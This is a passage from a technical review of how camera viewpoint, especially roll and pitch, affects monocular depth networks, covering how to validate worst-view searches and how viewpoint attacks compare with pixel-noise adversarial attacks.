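The true depth stays within about 3 cm of 20 m in every row. Real networks partly detect the tilt, so their errors should be smaller than these.

Alignment, which fits a scale and a shift in inverse depth before scoring, removes almost all of the error from a small pitch but not the error from roll. A small pitch moves every ground point up or down by a similar number of pixels. Since 1/Z = v/(fh), this changes the inferred inverse depth by nearly the same amount everywhere. For example, a downward pitch of 1° lowers it by about 0.012 m⁻¹ at both 5 m and 20 m. Roll makes one side of the image too near and the other too far, which no single scale and shift can correct.

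This may help explain why roll raised the average error in PDE while pan and tilt did not. Panning a level camera also leaves the horizon where it was, so part of that test should be easy for a network that relies on the horizon. The explanation is tentative because PDE aligns each object separately and includes fish, which do not stand on the ground.

The gravity prior suggested by Wong and colleagues' upside-down street photographs includes more than the horizon. A network can also learn, for example, that walls are vertical.

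### Rolled cameras in real scenes

The handheld scanner used for the new scenes in SpatialArena has a front camera pointing in the walking direction and two side cameras pointing up and sideways. The median roll is 5° for the front camera and 50° for the side cameras. Chen and colleagues compared the cameras' depth errors within the same 19 scenes.

In the median scene, the error on the side cameras was 2.14 times the front camera's error for VGGT-Ω, 2.16 times for MoGe-3 and 2.28 times for UniDepthV2. The side cameras had higher error in at least 18 of the 19 scenes. When Chen and colleagues grouped the images by roll, MoGe-3's AbsRel was 9.8% below 15°, 22.1% between 45° and 60°, and 23.5% between 60° and 90°.

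They conclude that the networks rely on a gravity prior learned from upright training images. However, the comparison does not isolate roll. The side cameras capture more façades, ceilings and sky, and their images often combine a wall or floor less than a metre away with a building tens of metres away. Such views may be difficult even when the camera is upright.

Chen and colleagues found that in the median image from the new scenes, the 95th percentile of true depth is ten times the 5th percentile, compared with 2.1 to 4.4 times in the public datasets they examined. The six best of the ten networks they analysed had errors of 11 to 19% between 1 and 5 m, and 25 to 35% below 1 m.

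All ten networks placed surfaces beyond 20 m too close to the camera. The average error in the logarithm of depth ranged from −0.18 for UniDepthV2 (distances typically 16% too short) to −1.03 for SenseNova-Vision, a vision-language model (64% too short). Alignment does not remove this error, because a single scale and shift cannot stretch distant surfaces without also displacing near ones. Depth estimates for views that contain both near and distant surfaces will therefore be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to roll.

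Tang and colleagues compared the same photographs before and after rotation, which helps separate the causes. On ScanNet, NYUv2 and ETH3D, random roll of up to 90° raised the error of Depth Anything V2 by 57% to 86%. Roll alone can therefore cause a large part of the doubling in SpatialArena. The rest could come from the direction of the side cameras, the range of depths, or differences between the networks, since Tang and colleagues did not test MoGe-3 or VGGT-Ω.

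Using video does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues compared 15 models on video clips from front and side cameras, and all of them did worse on the side clips, by a median factor of 1.7. The front and side clips mostly came from different walks, so differences in scenery also contribute to this figure.

Large roll affected VGGT-Ω least, with an error of 16.8% between 60° and 90°, compared with 23.5 to 31.6% for MoGe-3, UniDepthV2 and one version of Depth Anything 3. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that training on more varied camera orientations reduces dependence on upright views. That is plausible, but VGGT-Ω also differs from the others in its architecture and training data.

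### The poses that networks train on

People usually hold a camera upright, and cameras on cars and robots are mounted at a fixed height and angle. Tang and colleagues estimated the roll of 20,000 photographs from SA-1B, a large public image collection, and found that most were close to upright. The network they used was off by 25.9° on average on the depth test images, so the exact distribution is unreliable, but they confirmed by hand that the photographs with large estimated roll were tilted.

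To test whether a skewed training set causes the errors, Zhao and colleagues trained the same small network on sets of 10,000 indoor images that differed in their camera poses. One set followed the dataset's natural mix of poses. The other included only cameras within 5° of level pitch and between 1.45 and 1.55 m above the floor. They did this for InteriorNet, a synthetic dataset with almost no roll, and for ScanNet, where they also limited roll in the restricted set to 5° either way.

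They then tested both networks on images with the natural mix of poses:

| Dataset | AbsRel, trained on natural poses | AbsRel, trained on restricted poses |
|---|---|---|
| InteriorNet | 15.4% | 26.5% |
| ScanNet | 12.5% | 31.7% |

Each row compares networks with the same design and number of training images on the same test images, so these comparisons are the strongest evidence that training poses matter. But the restricted images may also have shown less varied rooms or objects, which could explain some of the difference.

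Even the network trained on the natural mix of poses did worse when Zhao and colleagues tested it on a uniform spread of poses. AbsRel rose from 15.4% to 18.3% on InteriorNet and from 12.5% to 17.7% on ScanNet. The errors at unusual poses often seemed to affect the overall scale of the depth map, and alignment would hide such errors.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a network without any photographs. Its only input was a map of how far away the floor and ceiling would be in an empty room, calculated from the camera's height, pitch and roll. The network still produced reasonable depths for the floor. Camera pose therefore carries a lot of information about depth, so learning the usual poses helps a network predict depth, but relying on them causes errors when the camera is held differently. To reduce these errors, Zhao and colleagues supply the pose to the network and vary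 it during training.

### A few degrees and tens of degrees

There is little evidence on turns of a few degrees. Gazzeh and colleagues tilted one panorama by up to 2° in half-degree steps. Error changed little for most networks, but ACDNet's rose by 9 to 19% from a starting value of 0.14. If that value is a mean squared error, the typical error in distance rose by only about 4 to 9%. A single image is also little basis for estimating how often a small tilt causes a much larger change.

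Tang and colleagues' mildest test covers roll from 0 to 15°, with an average of 7.5°. Depth Anything V2's average error across five datasets rose by 1.3 points, with about 60% of that increase coming from KITTI. AbsRel on KITTI rose from 7.7% to 11.5% in this test and was 11.8% for both larger ranges. On the other four datasets, the mildest test added 0.5 to 0.8 points.

The unusual result on KITTI may come partly from the shape of its images, which are about 1,240 pixels wide and 375 high. Rotating an image by 15° requires a canvas about 680 pixels high. If the network then shrinks the canvas to its normal working height, objects shrink to little more than half their previous size. This would explain some of the jump, but not why the error then levels off. A real car camera that rolled by 15° would not lose resolution in this way.

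These small-angle results for ordinary photographs were scored after alignment. They show that a slight roll usually does little damage to the estimated layout of a scene, but they do not measure how a slight pitch affects distances in metres. By the horizon calculation, one degree of pitch could cause a 30% error at 20 m. Van Dijk and de Croon found that pitch disturbed distance estimates in older driving networks, but comparable measurements on current networks are hard to find.

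Depth error increases when the camera rolls by tens of degrees, as shown by the rendered objects in PDE, the rotated photographs and the side cameras in SpatialArena. The increase ranges from less than a tenth to more than a doubling, depending on the network, the images and the angle.

The effect of large pitch is less clear. The front camera in SpatialArena pointed down by a median of 25°, yet VGGT-Ω had an error of only 8.4% on its images. Current networks may therefore handle a downward view of the ground much better than a rolled one, perhaps because people often point cameras slightly down. Zhao and colleagues found that DORN, a depth network from 2018, became unreliable when the pitch was more than 30° from level.

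## When a large error is a failure of the network and when of the test

A search over camera poses always returns a worst view, even for a good network. Narayan and colleagues wanted their search at Carnegie Mellon University to end at "meaningful failures" rather than at any large error. To conclude from a large error that the viewpoint fooled the network, a tester needs four premises:

1. The image contains enough information to estimate the depth.
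2. The image and the true depth are what a real camera and an accurate sensor would record at that pose.
3. The score measures an error that matters.
4. The error is larger than the worst of many ordinary views would be anyway.

An AbsRel of 40% can occur because the network estimated a staircase's depth wrongly or because the camera was inside a cupboard. The results table doesn't show which, so the tester has to check each of the test's premises separately.

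### Views that contain too little information

A photograph of a blank wall can look the same whether the wall is 1 m or 5 m away, so no network can recover the distance from it, although a network may still recognise a flat surface. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate errors of scale from errors of structure.

Most views are less clear-cut, and comparing networks on the same image helps to show whether the network or the test is at fault. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 networks on 4,406 images of everyday scenes and gave each network the camera's true focal length. A network failed on an image if fewer than half of its predicted pixel depths, in metres, were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. At least six networks failed on each of 387 images, but all 11 failed on only 16. Ten of those 16 showed an empty table, and one showed a large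 white wall.

If one network succeeds where another fails, the image probably contained enough information, but a success can also be luck. Many of the 387 images came from HAMMER, a dataset of tabletop scenes. MetricAnything-DepthMap was the only network to succeed on 123 of them. It was also the only network that tended to underestimate depth on HAMMER, so its bias may have happened to suit images on which the others overestimated. A shared failure doesn't prove that the information was missing either, because nine of the 11 networks use similar pretrained encoders and could share a weakness.

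HAMMER also allows a more direct test, because a robot arm carried the camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. Averaged over the networks, the failure rate was 49% for the empty table and 30% with objects. Adding the objects reduced the error in scale for 10 of the 11 networks, and the reduction was almost as large when Jiang and colleagues measured only the unchanged background. So the objects helped the networks judge the size of the whole scene. A tester could repeat this test on a view found by a search, by adding a chair to the 3D model and scoring the background again from the same pose. If most of the error disappears, the original view probably lacked a clue to size.

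Adding texture is not enough to prevent errors in scale. In another dataset, Jiang and colleagues compared plain boards with boards covered in posters or printed wrapping. Scale errors were larger on the printed boards in 41 of 44 comparisons, probably because a poster can be any size. The recordings followed different camera paths, so this evidence is weaker than that from the HAMMER pairs.

Optical illusions are harder to judge because the image contains plenty of detail, all of it misleading. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects almost 3,000 scenes with illusions, such as flat artwork that looks three-dimensional, and finds that they fool single-image, stereo and multi-view methods. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduces 26 real scenes with patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, and includes depth measured by a laser sensor. Two cameras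 at known positions can reveal that such a surface is flat, so a stereo method that predicts a hole has missed information in its input. From a single image, a hole may be the most reasonable prediction, just as a rectangular room is for the Ames room.

Testers can reduce the problem by discarding empty views. Narayan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University describe doing this for their starting poses, but a search can start at a well-furnished view and finish at a bare wall, so the final views need the same check. A strict filter could also remove plain corridors whose depth people judge easily. For doubtful views, the tester can show people only the image and ask which of two marked points is nearer. If they answer correctly, the image contains enough information for that judgement.

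### Views in which separate objects line up

Suppose the pole of a floor lamp 2 m away exactly covers the edge of a door frame 6 m away. From most viewpoints, the pole would interrupt the lines behind it, which shows that it is in front, but from this one it can look like part of the frame. Such an accidental view is rare in ordinary photographs, but a search for high-error viewpoints can move the camera towards it.

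The pole and the frame no longer line up once the camera moves. With a focal length of 500 pixels, moving the camera 5 cm sideways shifts the pole by 12.5 pixels and the frame by 4.2, so they separate by about 8 pixels. A tester can therefore measure the error at a ring of poses a few centimetres and a degree or two away from the worst view. If the error occurs at only one pose, the likely cause is an accidental view or a rendering fault. An error that persists across the ring is better evidence of a weakness in the network and is easier to reproduce with a real camera.

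In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested how accidental views differ from views that are merely unusual. They used nine networks that extract image features for recognition, and called a view unstable if its features differed strongly from those of neighbouring views. They split the unstable views into two clusters, one mostly of accidental views, such as a painting seen edge-on, and the other of views that are rare in training data.

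In a recognition test on rendered household objects, CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, had the correct category among its first five guesses for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unusual views and 3.0% of accidental views. The networks also agreed more about which views were accidental than about which were unusual. The average overlap between two networks' sets was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual ones, where 1 means identical sets.

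This fits the idea that accidental views hide the shape from any network, while difficulty with an unusual view depends more on what a network has learned. It is only indirect evidence for depth estimation, and on average the clusters matched a person's labels for only 78% of the views checked, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Faults in the image or the true depth

A z-buffer gives exact depth for a 3D model, but this is useful only if a real camera could be at the chosen pose. Many renderers skip surfaces closer than a set distance. If that distance is 10 cm, a camera facing a wall from 5 cm away shows the next room instead. The z-buffer also gives the depth of the next room, so the depth matches the image and the network may even do well. If the wall is at an angle, the renderer may remove only part of it and produce an image that no real camera could take.

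The Carnegie Mellon University team's collision penalty did not prevent clipping of this kind. A stricter rule would reject every camera pose within a fixed distance of a surface and every step that passes through one.

With real photographs, the measured depth can be wrong instead. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a program that assigns causes to depth errors, and compared its labels with annotations of the scenes. Its reflection label separated reflective regions from others fairly well in two real datasets, scoring 0.83 and 0.82 where 0.5 is chance, but scored 0.39 in a synthetic dataset. The program's strongest clue to a reflection was a nearby gap in the sensor readings, and rendered depth has no such gaps. The label therefore seems to depend more on the sensor's behaviour than on the surfaces. Ali and colleagues add that the measured depth may be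 wrong on mirrors and windows.

The rendered reference depth in SpatialArena has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues note that rendering fails most often near the camera, on reflections and on surfaces with little texture, where the laser gives no reading for comparison. Without their image filtering, a search could favour the places where the reference is wrong.

Small misalignments also matter at the edges of objects. Ali and colleagues found that most edge failures of the most accurate network they tested disappeared when they allowed a tolerance of two pixels. A view through a railing has many edges, so a slight offset between prediction and reference could make a usable depth map look very poor.

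### What the score rewards

A search that maximises AbsRel can favour viewpoints close to surfaces. An error of 0.2 m is 5% at 4 m but 40% at 0.5 m, so moving the camera from 4 m to 0.5 m from a surface raises the score eightfold even if the error in metres stays the same. Current networks do have higher relative errors below 1 m than between 1 and 5 m, but their errors in metres can be smaller at close range. For example, an error of 30% at 0.7 m is 21 cm, while 15% at 3 m is 45 cm. A fair test therefore compares the worst view with ordinary views that have a similar range of depths, and also gives the error in metres.

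δ1 has a different problem. If a network gets the shape right but every distance too large by a factor of 1.24, δ1 is 1. At a factor of 1.26, it is 0. A slightly different camera pose could therefore turn a perfect score into complete failure. Jiang and colleagues found that real networks come close to this behaviour. They evaluated the 11 networks with the true focal length and seven of them again without it, which produced 15,085 failures. In 78.8% of these, the structure was intact and only the scale was wrong. A search scored in raw metres would probably find mostly scale errors, which a search scored after alignment would miss.

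The method of alignment can change a score more than a change of viewpoint does. Chen and colleagues took fixed predictions for 5,205 images and fitted the scale and shift in several ways. Least squares gives large errors a strong influence on the fit, while a robust fit limits it. The table shows AbsRel in percent:

| Network | Robust fit to depth | Least-squares fit to depth | Robust fit to inverse depth |
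|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 6.56 | 10.40 | 6.42 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 8.04 | 12.49 | 7.51 |
| Lotus-D | 26.44 | 45.67 | 9.55 |
| Marigold v1.1 | 12.67 | 19.28 | 25.82 |

Fitting VGGT-Ω's predictions by least squares raised its measured error by 59%, although the predictions themselves did not change. Lotus-D predicts inverse depth, and fitting its output as depth nearly tripled its error. Marigold predicts depth up to scale and shift, and fitting its output as inverse depth doubled its error.

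When predicted depth is scaled by least squares, a few badly predicted pixels can raise the error for the whole image. Suppose nine pixels at 2 m are predicted correctly, while a tenth at 20 m is predicted at 10 m. *SpatialBench* (2026) aligns depth by the median ratio of true to predicted depth, which here is 1 and gives an AbsRel of 5%. A least-squares fit gives a scale of 1.74, which brings the distant pixel closer to the truth but moves the other nine to about 3.5 m and raises AbsRel to 67%. A search that uses least squares could therefore settle on a view because it contains a small, distant opening in the background whose depth is predicted badly.

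Common scores also miss some distortions that people notice. Wu and colleagues took the true depth maps of 95 synthetic scenes and distorted them in controlled ways, for example by making smooth surfaces bumpy or blurring the edges of objects. They showed people a photograph with a depth map and asked whether the depth was correct. People noticed bumpy surfaces, but the bumps had little effect on any of the nine widely used metrics, and hardly any on AbsRel. Scores that fit a scale and shift also missed changes in the scene's shape that people could see, because the fit removed them. A search that maximises AbsRel could therefore pass over a view in which the network turns a flat wall into waves.

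In one scene with an iceberg, Metric3D V2 had a lower AbsRel than Depth Pro, but Depth Pro did better on a score weighted to match human judgement. Depth Pro got the iceberg's size and the camera's tilt relative to the sea wrong, but its local shapes were better. A search for the worst view could therefore find different views depending on which score it used. Wu and colleagues don't claim that human judgement is the right standard for every use. An ordering loss is also only a partial remedy, since it captures little about how far apart two surfaces are.

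### The worst of many views

Even a network with no special weakness has a worst view, and it gets worse as the tester tries more views. Suppose the AbsRel at random views is normally distributed, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3%. The expected error at the worst view is then:

| Random views tried | Expected worst AbsRel |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% |
| 50 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 19.7% |
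| 10,000 | 21.6% |

With an average error of 10%, the ordinary spread alone would thus put the worst of 50 views near 17%. Real errors cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, which raises the figure further. With a lognormal distribution that has the same average and spread, the worst of 50 views would be near 19%. A search should therefore have to beat the worst result of random sampling with the same number of renderings.

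The largest error also tends to shrink when the tester measures the same view again. Suppose half of the variance comes from the camera pose and half from incidental details such as lighting. The error on the worst of 50 views is 6.7 points above the average, but only half of that excess can be expected to come from the pose. If the tester renders the same view with new lighting, the expected error falls from 16.7% to about 13.4%, and only the lower figure estimates how bad the viewpoint itself is.

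In tests at Carnegie Mellon University, random rotations alone lowered δ1 by about 25%, so a search that lowers it by the same amount does no better than random sampling. The team's gradient search did better, which supports the fourth premise, but part of its advantage may come from finding more rendering faults.

Views from the same room are not independent evidence. Ali and colleagues average their results within each scene before comparing scenes, and they fixed most of their rules before seeing the results. An earlier version of their project reported that different network designs had characteristic failure patterns, but these did not hold up across datasets. For a viewpoint search, the corresponding unit is the room, because fifty wins over random sampling in a single room might all reflect one odd piece of furniture. If the search and random sampling were equally good, the search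 would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning in all of ten rooms.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would begin with detailed scans of at least ten real rooms, so that the tester could later return with a camera. Before the search, the tester would fix the allowed poses, the minimum distance from surfaces, the alignment, the score and the number of renderings. Random sampling would use the same number of renderings as the search. The tester would then apply the checks for missing information, nearby poses and rendering faults to each worst view, and report how many views each check removed.

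The tester would need to compare each remaining view with an ordinary view of the same scene. Nugent and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks lack such pairs and so cannot measure how stable a network's accuracy is. The tester would report the error for both views in raw metres and after a robust alignment. If the conclusion depended on the alignment, the tester would have to say whether the network had misjudged the size of the scene or its shape.

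Identifying the cause requires a further experiment. Ali and colleagues asked five people to label 300 regions where a network had failed, and their program's explanations matched the people's consensus only at chance level. They also edited images to remove the supposed cause of an error, and made the same edit to similar regions without that label. Only one of the four edit tests supported the explanation. A tester who blames camera roll can run the equivalent experiment by turning the camera upright at the same position, then applying the same turn at positions where the rolled view caused no large error.

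The last step is to take photographs in the real room, at and around the worst pose, with a depth sensor beside the camera. Where a sensor works poorly, such as among leaves and branches, *Depth2Pose* (2026) is a partial substitute. It matches points between two overlapping photographs, uses the predicted depths to calculate how the camera moved, and compares the result with the movement reconstructed from many photographs. Bad depth should give a bad estimate of the movement, but the matched points alone can reveal much of it, so the benchmark includes a stricter version that relies more on the depth. The benchmark would be little help with a blank wall, which has few points to match.

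No published viewpoint search for depth estimation appears to meet this whole standard. The Carnegie Mellon project comes closest, but its results have not been confirmed with a real camera. SpatialArena's rolled views come from real cameras, but those cameras followed ordinary walking routes, so the results do not show how much larger a deliberate search could make the errors.

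## How viewpoint attacks differ from pixel-noise attacks

Pixel-noise attacks and viewpoint attacks both search for an input that raises a depth network's error. A colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains 2,764,800 values, and a noise attack can change each of them separately. A viewpoint attack changes only the six numbers that describe the camera's position and orientation, and the scene then determines every pixel.

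| | Pixel-noise attack | Viewpoint attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | About 2.8 million colour values | Three numbers for position and three for rotation |
| What stays fixed | Camera and scene | Scene, lighting and lens |
| True depth map | Unchanged | Changes with the pose |
| Meaning of "small" | No colour value changes by more than ε | The camera stays within a range of centimetres and degrees |
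| Could a camera take the image? | Hardly ever exactly as computed | Yes, if it can reach the pose and the 3D model is accurate |
| Access needed | The image data, and usually the network's weights | Control or prediction of the camera's position, and a way to test views |
| Successive frames | The attacker has to keep adding noise, usually new noise for each frame | The effect lasts while the camera stays near the bad pose |

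Controlling each pixel separately gives an attacker a large advantage. Zeng and colleagues measured this advantage on object classifiers, using a differentiable renderer and 233 images. Their pixel attack fooled AlexNet on every image. Changing the directions of the object's surfaces, which they could also adjust pixel by pixel, fooled it on 89% of the images. Changing the lighting or material, which affects many pixels at once, worked on only 30% and 19%, respectively. The scene attacks also had to keep each colour value within 18 levels of the original. A camera pose gives the attacker even less control, because each of its six numbers usually affects the whole image.

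The two attacks also suit different search methods. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) fooled image classifiers by rotating pictures by up to 30° and shifting them by up to about 10% of their size. Rotating a flat picture resembles camera roll, and shifting it roughly resembles a small pan or tilt, but neither produces parallax.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, a standard network labelled 92.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.7% when a 200-step gradient search chose the geometric changes, to 20.1% with the worst of ten random changes, and to 2.8% with the worst of all 775 combinations on a grid. Engstrom and colleagues found that the error has many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck, whereas gradient methods reliably find harmful pixel noise. A geometric attacker may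 therefore need only a few queries and no access to the weights.

In the depth searches at Carnegie Mellon University, by contrast, gradient ascent beat random sampling. The difference may come from the size of the search, since a grid can cover three numbers within narrow limits but not every camera position and orientation in a room.

### Why one budget cannot measure both

A camera with a horizontal field of view of 90° and an image 1,280 pixels wide has a focal length of 640 pixels, so a yaw of 1° shifts the centre of the image by about 11 pixels. If a black cupboard stands in front of a white wall there, a strip about 11 pixels wide at the cupboard's edge switches between black and white. A person would still see the same cupboard, but each value in the strip changes by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 50 times the largest noise limit that Wong and colleagues allowed, 0.02.

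Suppose a pixel-noise attack may change each pixel value by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the camera faces an edge that fades from black to white across a single pixel, a shift of 0.02 pixels, or a yaw of about 0.002°, already reaches that limit. A 1° turn can change a pixel from black to white, which is 50 times the limit. If the camera faces an evenly lit blank wall, the same turn changes no pixel values.

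The 1° turn can exceed the noise budget even when the change is averaged over the image. If ten black-and-white edges cross the image from top to bottom, the turn switches about 112 of the 1,280 columns between black and white. The root-mean-square change is then √(112/1,280) ≈ 0.30, while noise with a budget of 8/255 cannot exceed about 0.03.

Zeng and colleagues used a similar average to compare pixel attacks and changes to the scene on the same scale, since angles, distances and colours have different units. But the average pixel change is a poor guide to how much the scene appears to change. When they adjusted surfaces, lighting and materials together, the attack succeeded on 94% of the AlexNet images, with an average pixel change about three times that of the pixel attack. A strict pixel limit would have excluded many of these successes even if people saw the same object.

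Measuring the budget in degrees and centimetres causes a different problem, because turning and moving have no fixed conversion between them, and neither has one to ε. A 1° yaw shifts the image centre as far as a 3.5 cm sideways move shifts an object 2 m away, but for an object 20 m away the equivalent move is 35 cm. Jain and colleagues make the same point about the lack of a common measure for scene changes in general, and add that a useful measure would also have to approximate human perception.

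A noise budget covers few of the changes that make classifiers fail on ordinary video. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that fail under the tiny changes between consecutive frames, and found that 99.9% of this brittleness fell outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.

Formal guarantees have the same limitation. A proof that a network withstands all noise up to 0.02 does not cover a 1° turn of the camera. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem, because existing verification methods mostly cover bounded noise and simple flat transformations. Its method calculates how far each pixel value can change over a range of camera poses, then uses those bounds to check the network. It relies on homographies, so it suits turning cameras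 and flat surfaces but not parallax in a furnished room. Its practical test used a runway classifier, not a depth network.

### Whether protection against noise carries over

Adversarial training against noise gives little or no protection against rotation and shifting. Engstrom and colleagues tested noise-trained classifiers with their grid of rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network classified 6.0% of the pictures correctly under the worst change, compared with 2.8% for the standard network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise training reduced accuracy under the worst change from 26.0% to 1.2%.

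The MNIST result came mainly from shifts. With shifts alone, the noise-trained network scored 34% and the standard one 90%, while with rotation alone they scored about the same (72% and 71%). Training directly on geometric changes worked much better. A CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts got 69.2% right under the grid attack.

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tested transfer in both directions. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each network labelled correctly. In the last column, the attacker rotates and shifts the picture, then adds noise.

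| Trained against | Unaltered | Noise | Rotation and shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.7 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 84.9 | 56.6 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise, geometry and both, chosen at random | 83.7 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 40.2 |

Each specialised network was weak against the kind of change it hadn't been trained on. Training on both kinds kept most of the protection against each, but an attacker who combined them still did more damage than with either one alone.

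*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that the two kinds of robustness conflict in a simple artificial task. A classifier has to tell two classes apart, +1 and −1, using one strong clue at a known position and many weak clues. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each of which averages 0.02 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

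If an attacker moves every weak clue by 0.04 in the wrong direction, their sum averages −200 and gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time. The strong clue averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same noise barely affects it. But a small shift can move the strong clue to another position. A classifier that uses only the old position then gets a weak clue and does little better than guessing. The classifier therefore has to rely on the strong clue to resist noise but ignore it to resist shifts.

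The conflict need not be so sharp for photographs, because a network can recognise a wheel in many positions. The mixed network of Rowe and colleagues shows that a useful compromise is possible. In experiments on photographs and digits, Tramèr and Boneh found that training against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each kind alone.

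The order of training also matters, because the second stage can erase the benefit of the first. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise and on random rotations of up to 180° in either direction. A network trained first on noise and then on rotations got 84.0% of the rotated pictures right but none of the noisy ones. A network trained in the reverse order got 45.8% of the noisy pictures right but only 33.2% of the rotated ones, no better than a standard network.

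Kamath and colleagues had more success when they combined rotation and noise training and gradually made both harder. A network trained this way, starting with rotations, scored 37.2% on noisy pictures, 63.0% on rotated pictures and 66.6% on unaltered ones. Noise training alone gave 80.1% on unaltered pictures, 13.5 percentage points higher.

They conclude that stronger noise training progressively worsens robustness to geometric changes, based on how often a network keeps the same label when they rotate or shift the picture. The harm to accuracy was smaller. On rotated pictures, the noise-trained network scored 33.1% and the standard network 34.0%. These results, together with the mixed results of Engstrom and colleagues, suggest that noise training is an unreliable defence against geometric change, but not that it always makes a network more vulnerable.

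Comparable tests on depth networks are hard to find. *The RoboDepth Challenge* (2023) describes training a depth network together with a second network that generates harmful noise. *Beyond Classification* tests a denoising defence for DINOv2-based depth estimation against three pixel attacks. Neither defence targets a change of camera pose. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* comes somewhat closer because it trains on street views from two camera positions, but its attack is a harmful pattern on an object in the scene, not the camera position.

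The classifier results may not carry over to depth estimation. A classifier should give the same label after either added noise or a small camera turn. A depth network should keep its depth map unchanged under noise but change it correctly when the camera turns, and noise training doesn't train it to make that change. Adding noise to upright photographs also provides no examples of rolled scenes, so there is little reason to expect it to weaken the gravity prior.

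### Which attack is more realistic

One argument for treating viewpoint attacks as the more realistic threat is that pixel-noise attacks require control of the image after the camera has recorded it. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the noise attacks of Zhang and Wong and their colleagues as digital white-box attacks. An attacker with that much control could also replace the whole image, so small noise is useful mainly for avoiding detection.

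The attacker also has only 33 milliseconds to generate noise for each frame if the camera records 30 frames per second. Even the fast noise generator of Song and colleagues would be too slow. A universal pattern avoids the delay but usually does less damage. Further image processing can also weaken the noise, though Wong and colleagues found that blurring the attacked image did not completely remove the effect.

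A viewpoint attack avoids these problems, and the camera takes an ordinary photograph. But the attacker has to control the camera's position or predict it accurately. Suppose a search finds a region 10 cm long in which a car's depth estimate fails. At 10 m/s and 30 frames per second, the car moves 33 cm between frames, so it records at most one frame inside the region and misses it about 70% of the time. At the same frame rate, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would record about six frames there in 0.2 seconds. The attacker also needs a 3D model of the place, or enough time to test views with a similar camera.

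Tilting the camera's mount would have a more lasting effect, because the camera would stay at the wrong angle along the vehicle's whole route. Tilting it requires physical access, which also makes other attacks possible. The attack in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* places an extra lens on the camera, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* considers damage to the existing lens. Both changes can affect frame after frame without a search for camera poses that cause depth errors.

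Pixel-type attacks can also work in the physical world. Kusakabe and colleagues projected computed patterns onto real objects to make the objects disappear from the depth map. In a test on the small version of Depth Anything V2, the network assigned most of a locker the depth of the wall behind it, and only the locker's edges remained in the depth map. The attacker has to project light onto the object but needs no access to the robot's image data.

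Camera movement hinders some of these physical attacks. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) reports that earlier flat patches affected only a small part of the depth map and failed from various viewpoints, so its method computes a texture for the vehicle's 3D surface. Printed textures on model vehicles caused depth errors of more than 10 m. *π-Jack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also attacks through the physical scene, by exploiting the networks' reliance on perspective cues. An attacker who can place something in the scene may therefore do better with these methods than by waiting for the camera to reach a viewpoint that causes depth errors.

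Viewpoint failures are also more realistic because they can happen without an attacker, whereas computed noise is very unlikely to arise by chance. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, random rotations and shifts reduced a standard classifier's accuracy from 92.6% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.0% to 63.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Tang and colleagues showed that random roll also makes depth networks less accurate. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), which tests networks that control robots, treats image shifts and rotations as a separate class of disturbance because they represent camera misalignment, vibration and drift.

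A search for bad viewpoints is more useful for finding views that could cause accidents than for planning sabotage. The worst viewpoint it finds is a realistic risk if cameras come near that pose in normal use, even if no one could steer a camera there on purpose.

### Comparing both attacks on the same scenes

Published experiments that run both attacks on the same depth networks and scenes are hard to find. The survey by Hull and colleagues lists no attack that moves the camera to mislead a depth network. Rowe and colleagues compared noise with geometric changes on the same classifiers and pictures, but they transformed flat images instead of moving a camera through a 3D scene.

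Zeng and colleagues came closest to comparing the two attacks directly. On their rendered objects, pixel noise fooled the classifiers far more often than physical changes did with the same number of search steps. In a related test on answering questions about rendered scenes, they attacked 100 images for up to 500 steps, and pixel noise succeeded on 66 while physical changes succeeded on 22. These results do not show that camera movement is a weaker attack on depth estimation, because the physical attacks changed objects and lighting while the camera stayed still, and the search penalised large pixel changes.

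A comparison for depth could start from the same views in a set of 3D scenes and test each network under five conditions:

- random noise
- computed noise
- random camera poses
- searched camera poses
- computed noise added at the worst pose found

The tester would give each search the same computing time rather than the same number of steps, because a viewpoint search has to render a new image at each step and a noise attack does not. The tester would also try several search methods for each attack, since a weak search could make an attack look harmless.

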